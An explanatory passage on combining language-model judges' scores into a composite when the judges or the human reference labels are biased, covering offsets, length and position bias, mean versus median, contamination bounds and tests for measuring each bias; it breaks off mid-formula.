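# Combining evaluation scores when the judges or the human preference labels are biased

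## What a composite score is and the two ways its inputs can be biased

Developers often use language models to grade large numbers of AI-written answers. A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to say which of two answers is better. A panel, which some papers call a jury, is a set of judges that score the same items. The composite score is the single number produced by combining a panel's scores, and the aggregation rule is the function that combines them, such as an average, a median, a vote, or a formula fitted to data. People use composites to compare models, to route a request to the model most likely to handle it well, and to supply the reward when they train a new model. In most of these uses the composite substitutes for human judgement, so people fit it to human ratings or check it against them. The reference labels are the ratings treated as correct for that purpose.

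Combining scores helps when the judges' errors are in different directions, because such errors partly cancel. It helps much less against systematic bias, which is error in the same direction from item to item. Systematic bias can come from the judges or from the reference labels, and each source needs a different remedy.

### How a judge produces a score

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines a judge as a language model together with a rubric and a parser. The rubric names the qualities to assess and sets the scale and output format. For example, the truthfulness rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) runs from 0.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 and caps the score at 0.9 if even one core claim is demonstrably false. The model reads the rubric, the question and the answer, and writes its assessment. The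 parser, which is ordinary program code, then extracts the score from that text.

Parsing failures can bias the average. If the judge refuses or writes malformed output, a common fallback is to record a zero, which is then averaged in as though the judge had found the answer worthless. In Acharya and colleagues' data, parsing failed on an average of 3.4% of scores in one benchmark, but on a third of the multilingual prompts for the smallest judge.

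A judge can give an absolute score, rating one answer at a time on a fixed scale, or a pairwise verdict, choosing the better of two answers (sometimes with ties allowed). In either format, the prompt may include a known correct answer for comparison. In the pairwise format, each answer serves as a reference point for the other, and according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this format agrees better with humans. But pairwise verdicts can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so ranking N answers takes on the order of N² comparisons, while absolute scoring takes only N scores.

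Pairwise judging also magnifies small differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers, rewrote the losing one in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and asked the judges again. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under absolute scoring. When the answers were built to be equal in quality, absolute scoring produced ties in 85–93% of cases and pairwise judging in only 2–7%. The judges were four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger judges may well do better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), however, chose pairwise comparison for most of their tests in *Justice or Prejudice?*, arguing that context easily sways an absolute score when the judge has no reference answer.

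### From one judge to a panel

Early work usually used one large model as the judge, typically GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected that this was expensive and that such a judge favoured models from its own family. In one of their rankings, the GPT-4 judge put another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes put it fourth. Verga and colleagues proposed a Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL), made of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Part of GPT-4's shortfall came from its prompt, and telling it not to overthink closed most of the gap on one dataset. On another dataset, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

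The mean, the median and the majority vote are three simple aggregation rules that recur in this literature. If three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 1 out of 10, the mean is 5.3 and the median, or middle score, is 7. A majority vote first converts each score to a pass or a fail. If the pass mark is 6, two of the three judges pass the answer, so the panel passes it. Verga and colleagues used a majority vote for right-or-wrong verdicts and the mean for scores from 1 to 5, where three judges often produced no majority.

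A vote discards information that the raw scores contain. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a majority label records only the first, whereas averaged label frequencies can preserve the split. Li, Yu and Li (2026) draw this distinction in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They also found that, measured by right-or-wrong errors, 32 judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the judges tend to err together.

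*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on 300 patient records, using the mean of three judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the composite score. The median had no clear advantage over the mean because the judges mostly agreed. But the panel was consistently stricter than panels of human experts, and the evaluators later calibrated it on 300 expert scores. Switching to the median would have been unlikely to correct the strictness, because strictness shared by every judge affects the median as well as the mean.

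### Four kinds of error

Take five answers whose correct scores on a ten-point scale are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 (the numbers are invented for illustration).

- An offset adds the same amount to every score. A judge two points too generous gives 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10.
- Scale compression pulls scores towards the middle. A judge that squeezes the range 0–10 into 2–8 gives 3.2, 4.4, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.8.
- A content-dependent bias depends on some feature of the answer. If the second answer is much longer than the rest and the judge awards three points for length, the scores become 2, 7, 5, 6 and 8.
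- Random noise changes from run to run. One run might give 2.5, 3, 6, 5.5 and 8, and the next something else.

Repeating a judgment reduces only its noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same pairs of answers 50 times each and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. A majority vote over 11 repeats matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, though that verdict may itself be wrong. The study used only 29 tasks, and their answers were closely matched, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons may be more consistent.

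Ye and colleagues catalogue twelve systematic biases of judges. They test for them by altering an answer or a prompt in a way that should not change the verdict and checking whether it does. Four of the five biases below come from that catalogue.

- Position bias: in a pairwise comparison, the judge favours the answer in a particular place, often the first.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias: longer answers get better marks even when they are no clearer or more accurate.
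- Own-model preference, or self-enhancement: the judge rates text higher when the same model wrote it.
- Authority bias: a citation raises an answer's standing, even if the book cited does not exist.
- Agreeableness: the judge accepts nearly all the good answers and most of the bad ones too.

Length, authorship and citations produce content-dependent bias. Position bias is easier to handle because randomizing the order of the answers turns it into something like noise.

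Agreeableness tends to shrink the gaps between models' scores. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Beyond Consensus*, where they found that judges of programming feedback typically accepted over 96% of valid items but rejected under 25% of invalid ones. If a judge accepted exactly 96% of valid items and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones, a model whose feedback was valid 95% of the time would have about 95% of its output accepted, and a model whose feedback was valid 75% of the time would have about 91% accepted. The 20-point gap between the models would shrink to about four points.

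Newer models have these faults too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that stronger judges show less position and length bias but still show some, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that strong judges remain susceptible to several biases.

### Biased judges and biased labels

Sprejer and colleagues test a composite under two threat models, that is, two assumptions about which input has gone wrong.

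In the biased-judge case, some or all of the judges are biased but the human labels are sound, so the bias can be measured against the labels. If the panel scores two points above the humans, the builder can subtract two, and a model fitted to the labels will learn the correction automatically. Without labels, the builder has to rely on an aggregation rule that resists bad judges or on an assumption about how the bias appears in the scores.

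When the preference labels are biased, the target that the composite is fitted to is itself shifted. Sprejer and colleagues simulate three kinds of biased labels: annotators who rate up to two points too high or too low, annotators who add random variation of about three points either way, and annotators who avoid the extremes and compress the 0–10 scale into 2–8. They gradually raise the contamination rate, which is the fraction of labels that come from a corrupted source. The annotators were all played by a language model prompted with 14 personas, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the experiment is better evidence of how a fitted composite reacts to these distortions than of how often real annotators commit them.

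A gap between the composite score and the human labels does not show whether the judges or the labels are biased. If the composite averages 7 and the labels average 5, the judges may be generous or the annotators harsh. Subtracting 2 from the composite corrects it if the judges are generous, but adds a new error if the annotators are harsh. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as answers whose quality is known independently.

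The judges and the human labels can also be biased at the same time, which is perhaps the most awkward case. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. When judges and annotators share a bias, they agree more as it grows stronger, so checking one against the other gives false reassurance.

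### What human labels are for

Human labels do three different jobs, and a skew in them does different damage in each.

The first is fitting the composite to the labels. Sprejer and colleagues gave ten judges a rubric each and trained a model to predict the label, which was again simulated, from the ten scores. Jain and colleagues used real annotations of programming feedback to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects an item, then corrected the judges' verdicts on models that nobody had annotated. Labelling five further models for this took them about 200 person-hours. A composite fitted to skewed labels reproduces the skew on every new item.

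Evaluators also use labels to check whether a composite can be trusted, without changing the composite itself. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on each of 1,994 answers. If labels like these are biased, a judge with the same bias passes and an accurate one may fail. Holding out some of the labels for validation does not prevent this if the same annotators wrote all of them.

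Finally, human labels can themselves be aggregated votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer, and the votes are combined into a ranking. Even when no language-model judge is involved, any preference voters have for long or confident answers directly affects the ranking. That bias can also affect other evaluations that rely on the ranking. Verga and colleagues, for example, treated it as the truth when they validated their panel.

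### How to measure the error

Let y be the reference label of an item and c its composite score. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |c − y|. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (c − y)², which gives large errors more weight. Both are in points on the scale. R-squared, written R², compares the squared errors with the spread of the labels around their own mean ȳ:

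R² = 1 − Σ(y − c)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the composite does no better than giving every item the average label. Negative values are possible. (Some authors write R² for the squared correlation, which is a different quantity when there is an offset.)

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, can overstate how good a judge is when one verdict is rare. Only about 7.5% of the feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been about 92.5% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement.

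Rank agreement measures only how similarly two lists order the same items. Spearman's correlation compares the items' ranks in the two lists. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

The five invented answers give the following.

| Error | MAE | RMSE | R² | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
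| Offset of +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Compression to 2–8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Three points for length | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Random noise, one run | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

The offset lowers R² from 1 to 0 but leaves rank agreement unchanged, because adding the same number to every score preserves their order. If a composite's errors average zero, adding b to every score raises the mean squared error by exactly b², so R² falls by b²/s², where s² is the variance of the labels. Here b² and s² are both 4, so R² falls by 1.

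An offset in a judge's scores can still distort the ranking in two cases. If the scale stops at 10, a generous judge may give 10 to answers worth 8 and 9 alike, which loses their order. If the offset doesn't apply to every item, as when a generous judge scores half the answers and a strict one scores the other half, the composite will favour the answers the generous judge scored.

Correlation, like rank agreement, does not detect a constant offset between a judge's scores and human scores. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that scores 0.3 points below the humans on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Of their 54 real judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and 27 of those also passed the test based on kappa. The signed error, the average of c − y, is therefore worth reporting alongside the other measures. *When Consistency Does Not Mean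 Reliability* (2026) reports average signed errors of +23.04 and +9.54 points against human ratings for two small judges, with mean absolute errors of 27.71 and 18.64. Most of the first judge's error therefore came from scoring too high.

Which measure to use depends on what the score is for. An offset that is the same for every answer doesn't change which answer scores highest, so it does no harm when the goal is to pick the best one. It does matter if a model is released only when its composite exceeds 7, because an offset that inflates scores by two points would let through a model that deserves little more than 5.

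## Work out what a biased judge does to the composite

If you have a model of how a biased judge's scores arise, you can use simple algebra to predict how far the judge moves a composite score. The usual model treats the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus several kinds of error.

### The parts of a judge's score

Write the score that judge j gives to answer i as

s_ij = q_i + b_j + w_j·f_i + e_ij

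Here q_i is the answer's true quality and b_j is the judge's offset. The feature f_i is a property that should not affect the score, such as length, and w_j is the judge's sensitivity to it. The noise e_ij averages zero. If f_i is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, a judge with w_j = 3 gives every long answer three extra points.

Scale compression fits the same formula if the feature is quality itself. A judge that compresses the range 0–10 into 2–8 gives a response of quality q a score of 2 + 0.6q. This equals q + 2 − 0.4q, so the judge's offset is 2 and its sensitivity to quality is −0.4.

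*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates such terms by regression. The regressions include effects for the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's length. They also include a term for each pairing of grader and model, which captures a grader's preference for its own model's answers. The examples use simulated scores, so they illustrate the method but don't measure any real judge's bias.

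Adding points is only an approximation, because a judge cannot give 12 out of 10. Dubois and colleagues therefore add the terms on a hidden continuous scale and let estimated cut-offs convert the total into a whole-number score. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with the problem in a similar way. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to judges of summaries:

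log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

P(c) is the probability of score c, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the severity of the quality dimension, and τ_c is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. One extra unit of severity multiplies the odds of the higher score by 0.37. This lowers the score only slightly when the top score was nearly certain, and more when the summary is middling. The calculations below use plain points, which work well enough except near the ends of the scale.

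### What averaging removes

Let c_i be the mean of N judges' scores for answer i, and let a bar stand for an average over the judges. The error of the mean is then

c_i − q_i = b̄ + w̄·f_i + ē_i

If each judge's noise has variance σ² and the judges err independently, the expected squared error is

(b̄ + w̄·f_i)² + σ²/N

Only the noise is certain to shrink as the panel grows. With an average offset of 2, no content-dependent bias and a noise variance of 1, the root mean square error is 2.24 for one judge, 2.05 for five and 2.00 for a hundred. (If the judges tend to err together, even the noise term stops short of zero.)

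If the composite is the mean of N judges' scores, a bias in one judge shifts it by 1/N of that bias, so adding judges without the bias reduces its effect. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

| Source of error | Repeat the same judges | Add items | Add judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| Bias of one judge | stays | stays | shrinks |
| Bias shared by all judges | stays | stays | stays |

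(The table assumes that added items have the same features as the old ones. A length bias would average out over items only if the system's answers were no longer than its rivals'.)

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese-language practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their offsets from the human scores ranged from +30 to −189 and averaged −88, so the mean of all twelve judges would still be 88 points below the human scores. Some of that gap may come from the human graders, because the essay-correction platforms that supplied the scores do not document who graded the essays. But the judges were also strict on four sets of English essays, where two trained raters scored each essay. All 11 judges that scored these essays were stricter than the raters on every set, by about 19% of the score range on average,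 while the two raters differed by 1% or less.

Sunkavalli's variance estimates also show why adding judges works better than repeating one. The variance is 4,048 for differences in offset between judges, 3,716 for judges' particular reactions to essays and prompts, and 1,877 for noise between repeats. If the judges are independent draws from a large pool, one judge's score from a single reading typically differs from the pool's average by 98 points. A hundred readings by that judge reduce the difference only to 88, while one reading by each of five judges reduces it to 44. Neither approach brings the pool's average closer to the human scores.

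Adding questions has a similar limit. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive the variance of a model's average score over n questions, with m answers to each question and K judges drawn from a panel of K_tot:

Var = σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K)·(K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The four variances are for questions (α), repeated answers to one question (β), leftover noise (ε) and judges' offsets (γ). Only the judge term is not divided by n, the number of questions. For GPT-5.2 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, scored by one of five judges, the judge term is 0.339 and the other three terms total 0.016. Doubling the number of questions would halve that 0.016 but would not change the judge term.

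Using all five judges brings the judge term to zero, but only because Zhu and colleagues define each offset relative to the panel's average. They acknowledge that a bias shared by all five judges is part of that average and so does not appear in the formula.

Content-dependent bias can survive averaging too. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 small models, of up to 14 billion parameters, score answers before and after GPT-4 changed their style but not their meaning. On a scale from 1 to 10, superficial formatting and emojis moved the panel's mean by 0.51 points on average, and a fake citation moved it by 0.33. These are absolute changes, so they include some noise and movement in the wrong direction.

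### Five judges and one long answer

Suppose five judges score two answers from 0 to 10. Answer A should score 7, and answer B, which is long, should score 6. A biased judge adds 3 points to long answers. If we ignore noise for now, every judge gives A a 7 and every unbiased judge gives B a 6.

| Biased judges | Mean of B | Median of B | Higher by the mean | Higher by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
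| 0 | 6.0 | 6 | A | A |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6 | B | A |
| 3 | 7.8 | 9 | B | B |
| 4 | 8.4 | 9 | B | B |
| 5 | 9.0 | 9 | B | B |

Each biased judge raises the mean by 0.6 points, so two are enough to put B ahead. The median doesn't change until three of the five judges are biased, and then it rises by the full 3 points. With three biased judges the mean is only 1.8 points too high, so the median is the worse rule in that case.

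The median can also wrongly rank B above A when the mean ranks them correctly. If the bias were 1.5 points instead of 3, three biased judges would raise B's mean to 6.9, still below A, but its median to 7.5.

If m of N judges add w points to the worse of two answers whose true scores differ by g, the mean ranks the worse answer higher when m·w/N exceeds g. The median does so when more than half the judges are biased and w exceeds g. The median is therefore the better choice when a small group of judges has a large bias, and the mean is better when most of the panel has a mild one.

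When scores are noisy, the median protects against biased judges less than the table suggests. With two biased judges out of five, the median for B is usually the highest of the three unbiased judges' scores. If each judge's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that score averages about 6.8. A still leads on average, but by 0.2 points instead of 1, and B will win many individual runs.

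*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) suggests that a bias of three points is large. It compared ten recent models, under various prompts and scales, with human ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. The average bias was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the largest was 0.76, or about 1.3 points on a ten-point range. At 1.3 points, it would take four biased judges out of five to put B ahead.

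But these are averages over all items, so they can hide a bias that affects only some. A judge that adds 3 points to one item in ten has an average bias of 0.3. Essay scoring also produced much larger errors than sentence rating. On one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, the strictest judge scored below the trained raters by 42% of the score range.

A much smaller bias is enough to change the ranking when the candidates' scores are close. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench results, the panel means of the top three models are within 0.14 points of one another on a ten-point scale. If only one of those models decorated its answers, and the panel raised its score by the half point that Zhao and colleagues measured, the decoration could decide the ranking.

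### When an offset changes a ranking

When the same judges score both answers, the error in the difference between the two composites is

(c_A − c_B) − (q_A − q_B) = w̄·(f_A − f_B) + ē_A − ē_B

The offsets have cancelled, even if they differ from judge to judge. Length bias cancels as well if the two answers are equally long.

The offsets no longer cancel if a judge's scores are missing for only one system. Removing judge j from a panel of N shifts that system's composite by (b̄ − b_j)/(N − 1), where b_j is judge j's offset and b̄ is the full panel's mean offset. Suppose four judges have no offset and the fifth scores every system two points too high. The full panel's composite is then 0.4 points too high, so a system without the fifth judge's scores is at a 0.4-point disadvantage.

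Zhu and colleagues' published scores show how this could happen, because their five judges also score one another's answers. On MT-Bench, the panel means are 8.75 for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.72 for GPT-5.2 and 8.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an evaluator worried about own-model preference deletes the Gemini judge's scores for the Gemini model, that model's composite falls to 8.47 and it drops from first place to third. Barring every judge from scoring its own model gives the same order, because Gemini is the most generous judge and only the Gemini model loses that judge's scores.

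Deleting the Gemini judge for every model is fairer. Gemini and GPT-5.2 then tie at 8.47, and Claude has 8.36.

Alternatively, the evaluator could estimate the missing score. On average, the Gemini judge scored the other four models 0.86 points above the remaining judges. Assuming the same margin for the Gemini model gives it a composite of 8.64, in second place. This estimate is rough because the margin varied by model; it was 1.26 points for Claude but only 0.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

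The same data contain another sign that the judges differ by more than an offset, since the five judges put three different models first.

Scoring everything with every judge may cost too much. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each one scores an equal share of every model's answers and their average offsets cancel. They tested this by resampling their MT-Bench scores with a budget of five judge calls per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of runs when one judge scored everything, 33% when each answer went to a random judge, and 20% under rotation. Having all five judges score a single answer gave 27%, because the budget then covered fewer different answers. These figures measure disagreement with the full panel, so a bias shared by the panel would not raise them.

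Replacing a judge partway through an evaluation has the same effect as a missing judge. In Sunkavalli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a panel of five judges replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, every system evaluated afterwards would lose about 27 points out of 1000 relative to those evaluated before.

### The bias of the mean under contamination

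So far a biased judge has been biased on every item with the relevant feature. Acharya and colleagues instead model a judge that fails some of the time. Judge i draws a fraction α_i of its scores, its contamination rate, from a corrupted source whose average is μ_i. Its other scores are correct on average. For an answer worth q, the judge's expected score is

(1 − α_i)·q + α_i·μ_i = q + α_i·(μ_i − q)

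Averaging over the panel gives the bias of the mean:

bias = (1/N)·Σ α_i·(μ_i − q)

If every judge has the same rate α and the same corrupted average μ, the composite's average bias is α·(μ − q), which doesn't depend on N. Suppose parsing fails on 10% of scores and the software records zeros. An answer worth 7 then loses 0.7 points on average, however many judges are on the panel. The formula also reproduces the five-judge example, where two of the five judges have a bias of 3 and the composite's bias is 2/5 × 3 = 1.2.

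Acharya and colleagues conclude from this formula that the mean has "unbounded bias" under any positive contamination, regardless of the size of the panel. In the proof, one judge has a positive contamination rate α_i and the others are unbiased. If that judge's corrupted scores are q + N·B/α_i, the bias of the mean is (α_i/N)·(N·B/α_i) = B, and B can be arbitrarily large.

This step of the proof requires scores that can be arbitrarily large. If one of five judges returns corrupted scores 10% of the time, those scores must be 50 points above the true value to bias the composite by 1 point, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Acharya and colleagues restrict true scores to the range from 0 to K but allow the parser to return any real number, and the proof is valid under that assumption.

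If the parser enforces the scale, μ_i also lies between 0 and K, and it can differ from q by at most K. So

|bias| ≤ α·K

where α is now the average contamination rate of the panel. The exact limit depends on the answer and is α times the larger of q and K − q. For an answer worth 7 out of 10 and a rate of 10%, the bias lies between −0.7 and +0.3.

At Acharya and colleagues' average parse-failure rate of 3.4%, parse failures therefore shift a ten-point composite by at most 0.34 points. Their worst judge, with a 33% failure rate, could shift a three-judge panel's composite by up to 1.1 points even if the other two never failed, which is enough to reorder close competitors.

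The most dramatic experiment in *ROPOLL* also depends on scores outside the scale. On a benchmark rated from 0 to 4, Acharya and colleagues corrupted 40% of the scores, drawing the corrupted values from a distribution centred ten points above the true value, with occasional enormous outliers. The mean had a root mean square error of about 4,951, while the geometric median, a version of the median for several ratings at once, had an error of 9.2. Even 9.2 is more than twice the width of the scale, so clipping every score to the range 0–4 would have beaten both results.

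The mean and the geometric median differed much less when the corrupted scores stayed on the scale. In the panel that Acharya and colleagues examined most closely, the two rules' root mean square errors differed by at most 0.3 points when scores were replaced with zeros or with their mirror image on the scale. In another panel, replacing 30% of scores with random extremes gave an error of about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median.

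Acharya and colleagues explain the small gap by describing zeros and mirrored scores as "mean-preserving", but their formula does not generally support this. For an answer worth 3 out of 4 and a contamination rate of 30%, zeros shift the expected mean by −0.9, mirrored scores by −0.6 and random extremes by −0.3. Yet the robust rule gained most under random extremes, which biased the mean least. A likelier explanation is that random extremes tend to fall at opposite ends of the scale, whereas two judges who both give zero outvote the sound judge in a panel of three.

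So the claim of unbounded bias applies to a pipeline that accepts numbers off the scale. If four judges correctly give an answer 7 out of 10 and a fifth writes 85, the mean is 22.6 if the parser accepts the 85, 7.6 if it clips it to 10, and 7 if it rejects it. On any scale, though, adding judges with the same failure rate does not reduce the bias. The limit of α·K also applies only to the average over many scores. If two judges in a panel of three correctly give a single answer 9 and the third gives it 0, the mean falls to 6.

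For a ranking, it matters whether the failures affect all systems equally. If zeros replace 10% of every system's scores, each expected composite is 90% of its true value and the order stays the same. If zeros replace 10% of only one system's scores, a system with a true composite of 7 has an expected composite of 6.3 and falls behind a system at 6.5.

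## Measure each judge's bias and the errors the judges share

The formulas in the previous section require three inputs: each judge's offset, its sensitivity to irrelevant features such as length, and the correlation between the judges' errors. An evaluator can estimate the offset and sensitivity by testing one judge at a time, using reference labels for the offset. Estimating the correlation requires every judge's scores for the same items.

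Most of the single-judge tests work like those of Ye and colleagues, by changing something irrelevant and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would have changed anyway because judges are noisy, so it helps to run the unchanged prompt twice first and count the disagreements. In Yagubyan's repeats, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict, so two runs of the same prompt could disagree on up to 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or 23.5%, of comparisons. If a test changed 25% of such a judge's verdicts, noise could account for nearly all of the changes.

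### Swap the order of the answers

You can test for position bias by showing the judge each pair twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. If its choice changes, the judge chose either whichever answer came first both times or whichever came second both times. Noise alone produces these two outcomes equally often. If the choice changes for 20 of 100 pairs, and the judge chose the first answer both times in 16 of them, it probably favours the first position.

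*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, includes this test on the 419 answer pairs of LLMBar, a deliberately difficult benchmark. The judges were four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7–14.7%. The 14.7% rate was from the newest release, M2.7, although with 419 pairs the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way.

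Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed when the answers' order was swapped was −0.957. This is partly arithmetic, because when one answer in each pair is better, a judge that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that changes 32% of its verdicts therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders.

### Pad an answer without adding content

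One way to test for length bias in pairwise verdicts is to add text with no new content to the losing answer and count how often it then wins. For absolute scores, the test is to score each answer before and after padding and average the signed changes. This average estimates the sensitivity w_j in the previous section's formula.

The measured bias also depends on the padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used one fixed, generic string as padding and measured a bias of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 13% for the MiniMax models. A fixed string is very unlikely to improve an answer by accident, but it doesn't look much like ordinary wordiness. A language model can write more natural padding, but someone then has to check that the padding hasn't added useful detail or new mistakes.

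### Twelve biases on one benchmark

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* takes the second approach in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for twelve biases. The tests for each bias started from 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. For seven of the biases, including those for length, citations and formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the feature and the better one lacked it. Other tests swapped the order, added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or put a statement of the writer's gender or race before the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reassessed the pairs with altered answers, and the benchmark kept only the 291 to 397 pairs per bias where its choice still matched the human preference.

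The table gives the benchmark's main measure, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong, for seven of the eighteen models. The last column gives the fall in accuracy over all the tests, calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Majority claim | Position | All twelve | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
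| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 20.0 |

The two summary columns differ because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. Much of the stronger judges' apparent sensitivity is therefore probably instability, or a bias against the added feature, rather than a bias toward it.

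Training a model specifically to judge didn't protect it. Prometheus 7B, which was trained this way, had the highest overall rate of the eighteen, though it is also small and fairly old.

The table also helps with choosing a panel. o4-mini is prone to length bias and Kimi K2 to position bias, so each could dilute the other's bias. But all eighteen models, including seven reward models trained to output a score directly, reversed at least 11% of their correct verdicts in the length test and at least 12% in the formatting test. A panel may well share these biases. The benchmark may understate them, because the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro removes pairs where the added feature misled Gemini.

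### Reorder or relabel the rubric

A judge can give the same answer a different absolute score when only the instructions change. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5 with a rubric that described the scores in ascending order. They then listed the descriptions in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

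On 2,780 answers from the BiGGen Bench benchmark, reversing the rubric changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, 24.2% of DeepSeek-V3's, 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's, 31.0% of Mistral Small's and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Most of the changed scores moved by one point. Using Roman numerals changed 16.5% of GPT-4o's scores. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. This reduces noise but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. They reported no repeat runs, so an unknown part of these changes may be noise.

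A score can change without getting worse. Spearman's correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the reversed rubric and to 0.595 with the random one. Adding a reference answer marked 5 had the largest effect, changing 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, yet it gave some of the best agreement with humans. Reference answers marked 1 to 4 were riskier because they pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models towards their own mark.

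So an evaluator should compare each version of the prompt with human scores rather than simply pick the one that changes the scores least. Recording the average signed change for each judge is also useful, because judges on a panel usually share a rubric, and if rewording it raises all their scores, the composite score rises too.

### Compare the judge's own family with other models

To test for own-family preference, have the judge and human annotators score answers from the judge's own family and from other models. Let s be the judge's score and y the human score. The preference is

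D = average of (s − y) on own-family answers − average of (s − y) on other answers

The subtraction removes the judge's offset, but a positive D could still have a cause other than favoritism. For example, the judge's family may write long answers that every judge overrates. To account for this, you can calculate D for judges from other families on the same two groups of answers and subtract their average from the first judge's D.

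Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores show why the human scores are necessary. Their panel averages imply that the Gemini judge scored the Gemini model about 1.4 points higher than the other four judges did, roughly half a point more than its average margin on other models. Its margin for Claude was almost as large, so the judge may favor its own answers or may be generous to strong answers in general. JudgeBiasBench does not cover own-family preference, so a judge that does well there still needs this test.

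### The effective number of judges

The single-judge tests don't reveal how much another judge would add to a panel. That depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the judges already there. Suppose each of N judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation g. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of gσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

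Var = σ²·[1 + (N − 1)g]/N

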